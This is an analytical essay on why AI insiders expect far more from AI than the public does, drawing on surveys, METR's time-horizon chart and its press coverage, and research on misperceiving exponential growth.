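Independent polls provide little direct evidence on the 39% figure, because most measure how people feel about AI, not what they expect it to be able to do. Stanford HAI (2026) reports one exception, in which experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030 and the public expected 10%. The public's figure is much lower than the 28% in Anthropic's survey, probably in part because it measures how much people expect AI to be used, while Anthropic's measures what they think AI could do. Both surveys found a large gap between insiders and everyone else.

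The same Stanford chapter reports that 73% of experts, but only 23% of the US public, expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) traces the report's comparison of the two groups to a 2024 Pew survey, which predates most of the models described here.

### What people learn from using AI

People who use AI expect more from it. In Anthropic's survey, 56% of Americans who regularly used AI at work expected it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% did.

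The figures cannot show whether using AI raises people's expectations, because people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to try it. Suppose there are as many regular users as non-users. If 67% of optimists and 38% of everyone else had chosen to use AI regularly, and using it had changed nobody's mind, the survey would still have found that 56% of users and 28% of non-users were optimists.

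Regular AI users expected somewhat more of AI than their field as a whole, but much less than Anthropic's staff did. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030. Regular users in those fields expected 40%, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

Better access to models might still help explain the rest, although TecnoAndroid argues that it can't, because staff would then have a higher opinion of current AI too. Staff often try models before release and have large budgets for using them, so they may have watched several generations improve closely. That could affect how fast they expect AI to improve without changing their view of what it can do now. But people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take a job at an AI company, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

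Another Anthropic survey linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. According to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of*, people who delegated more work to Claude expected AI to do a larger share of their work within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. But all groups expected a similar pace of improvement, and The Decoder quotes Anthropic as calling the answers "strikingly consistent".

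The Claude users therefore disagreed about the present but agreed about the pace. Anthropic found the opposite when it compared its staff with the public. One possible reason is that Claude users have all seen the same product improve, while many other Americans have no such experience to extrapolate from.

People who expect more of AI don't necessarily worry about it more. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), 54% of daily AI users and 70% of people who didn't use AI were worried about job losses. In the survey of Claude users, those who delegated the most were also more optimistic about their pay and job security, though people whose jobs suit AI well may simply be more willing to use it.

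Personal experience can also mislead people about how useful AI is. In METR's 2025 trial, expert developers doing familiar work estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down, according to The Indian Express, which reprints a New York Times article. METR later estimated a real speed-up of about 20% with newer models, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with figures from any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them, including the 59% and 26% in Anthropic's study.

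People's expectations probably also depend on which model they have used. Someone who tried a free chatbot two years ago and someone who pays for the newest agent have both used AI, but their experiences have little in common. People who have used weaker models probably expect less, though the figures for regular users are not broken down by model.

### Launches, habits and memorable examples

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in August 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, but only 3 points higher than o3, which came out four months earlier. People who had kept up with the latest models may have been disappointed because they saw a small improvement after the number in the name had led them to expect a large one. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same model would probably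 have seemed much more impressive.

A model launch could also raise expectations. Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September 2026, and the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain a five-point rise. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and AI also solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Either event, or something else, might have changed people's minds, and two surveys a month apart are too few to show a trend. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers hardly moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

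Over longer periods, attitudes toward AI have been stable. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52% in the year to June 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 10% to 9%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch index rose by about 15 points. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found attitudes broadly similar to those in its 2022 survey.

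These results fit the idea that people quickly get used to new abilities. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Such adjustment could keep opinion steady during rapid progress. Suppose that models improve by 1.2 points a month, about the recent pace on the Epoch index, and that each month a person's sense of what is normal moves halfway towards the current model. The newest model will soon seem about 2.4 points better than normal, and that gap will stay the same for as long as progress continues at that pace.

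This is only an illustration, and the polls support other explanations equally well. People might be concerned about AI for reasons largely unrelated to its capability, such as distrust of the companies that make it. They may also not have noticed the progress.

Single examples can have more influence than averages because they are easier to remember. Someone who gives 20 tasks to a model that succeeds 90% of the time has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is still 18%. Social media strengthens this effect. If a million people each make one request and the model fails once in 1,000 times, there will be about 1,000 failures to share, and the successes will mostly go unmentioned.

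A striking success can mislead in the same way, since it doesn't show how many attempts failed. Critics and enthusiasts both rely on individual cases. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, cites a model's failure to label the letter "r" correctly as a reason to doubt broad claims about progress. The failure is good evidence that success at programming doesn't guarantee success at everything, but it is almost no evidence of how fast models are improving.

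### What companies and the news tell people

AI companies have trouble persuading people that rapid progress is real. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives often judge by their own experience and don't understand the excitement. If companies warn that future AI could be dangerous, people ask why they are racing to build it, and critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. Yet the companies see new models weeks before the public does, so they may be describing progress that nobody else can check.

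Bold predictions could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar work, and that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expected it to replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months. The same article describes Anthropic's own finding that companies were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could theoretically do. A person who hears such a prediction and sees little change at work might reasonably discount the next one. None of the polls here measured whether this happens.

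News reports can also slightly change the claims they repeat. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* opens with the claim that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey question was whether AI would be able to make one, which is a weaker claim.

People seem to apply what they hear about AI to the economy more than to themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not expect to lose their own jobs. The Claude users worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves, and only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs. This may be wishful thinking, but both expectations could be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, job losses would be very large, and 90% of workers would still be right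 to expect to keep their jobs.

Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Most staff expected the US unemployment rate to exceed 12% by 2030, whereas most workers in the public survey expected no more than about 8%. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI's capabilities, not in their views of how the labour market works.

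### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

A common explanation for low expectations is that people are bad at extending exponential trends. *Misperception of exponential growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) tested this by showing people series of numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asking them to estimate later values by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of it improved the estimates.

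METR's time horizons show how large such errors could be for AI. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Someone who expected it to keep growing by the same number of minutes each month would have predicted a little over an hour by April 2026, and someone who expected the same percentage growth each month would have predicted about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was about 16 hours, so even someone who understood exponential growth would have guessed much too low.

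It is unclear how much this bias affects public opinion about AI. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants saw a series of numbers, but most people have never seen a series of AI scores and may not be extrapolating at all. The low forecasts described in the previous section came from people who had seen the numbers, and those forecasts had other causes too. A direct test would be to show people real AI results up to some past date, ask them to predict the next ones, and compare their errors with those of people who saw the same numbers under a neutral label.

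The opposite mistake is to assume that a doubling will continue indefinitely. Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the idea that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doing so. At that rate, a 7.5-pound baby would weigh a trillion pounds soon after turning 12. Marcus is right that such growth has to stop eventually. But the comparison doesn't help predict when AI progress will slow, because we have no earlier cases to learn from, as we do with billions of babies.

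### How METR's chart became famous

When METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, Marcus and Davis noticed that posts on social media applied it to tasks in general, though the paper did not claim that it could be. By spring 2026 the chart had reached newspapers, broadcasters and Wall Street. The Indian Express reports that investors study it for signs that the AI boom is ending or speeding up, that AI companies compete for the longest horizon, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. It adds that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart supports the global stock market.

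The evidence that METR's chart influences investment and markets is mostly anecdotal. There is much stronger evidence that many people in technology and finance watch it. AI companies had many other reasons to invest, including rapidly growing revenue, and the article includes no measurement of how share prices react to METR's results.

Several press descriptions simplified the measurement. The table compares phrases from The Indian Express; Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), which carries a Sky News report; and Thompson's *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026).

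| Description | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months (Coast FM) | The length of software tasks that models complete at a fixed success rate doubles |
| Agents complete the tasks "reliably" (The Indian Express) | Agents succeed half the time |
| People wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck (The Indian Express) | How long the tasks take people |
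| Claude Opus 4.6 can do tasks of more than 14 hours (Thompson) | About 12 hours, after a correction two weeks before the article, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours |

These articles also contain warnings. The Sky News report explains the 50% success rate and says a business run on such a system wouldn't last long. The Indian Express notes that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. Thompson, who set out to correct misunderstandings, argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. But a reader who remembers only the rising line and one figure in hours will miss these warnings.

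Witkin argues that METR chose the more impressive result to publicise. Among tasks that take people at least a minute, no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half. Witkin thinks a chart of these results would have attracted far less attention. That is probably true, and the 30% figure deserved more publicity. However, it measures how well models from early 2025 performed, not how fast models were improving, and METR's paper found similar rates of improvement on the messier and tidier tasks.

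METR's staff have repeatedly tried to correct the public's reading of the chart. In a January note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He thought it mattered little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Kwa also warned that people cannot safely hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

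Kwa still stood by the long-run growth rate, but much of the public excitement was about single models. After the Claude Opus 4.6 result, Joel Becker, also at METR, told Sky News that staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing. METR later recommended an MIT Technology Review article that covered common misunderstandings of the chart and called it the most misunderstood graph in AI.

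METR's researchers doubted the precision of individual results far more than they doubted that AI was improving quickly, and the corrections were not meant to calm people down. Becker had stopped paying into a pension after studying the trend and described the situation as serious and accelerating. When a reporter asked the researchers how likely AI was to begin improving itself explosively in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to about 10%.

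Enthusiasts in the public debate shared the time-horizon chart, and sceptics shared the trial from the same organisation in which AI slowed developers down. Both results could be correct, because the chart measured what AI agents could do alone on tidy tasks and the trial measured how much AI helped experts on projects they knew well.

### What would show why expectations change?

A single survey can show that AI users have higher expectations than non-users, but not whether the use or the expectations came first. Surveying the same people again helps, because researchers can see whether those who start using AI between two interviews then raise their expectations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, interviewed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. Such a pattern still wouldn't prove that using AI raises expectations,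 because something else, such as a new job, could lead a person both to start using AI and to think differently about it.

Polls that repeat a question with new samples, like Pew's, show whether overall opinion has changed. Anthropic also plans to repeat its YouGov survey. But a poll run only once or twice a year cannot separate the effects of individual model releases, because several major ones usually come out between rounds.

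In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think of the number of COVID-19 infections as growing in a straight line. In a randomized experiment, correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing. Sky News reports that many people in technology compare AI's growth to the pandemic, so a similar experiment on AI would be worth running.

Researchers could show METR's chart to a group of people and explain the 50% success rate to only half of them, or they could give half of a group a three-month subscription to the best available model. With about 1,500 people in each half, either study would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.
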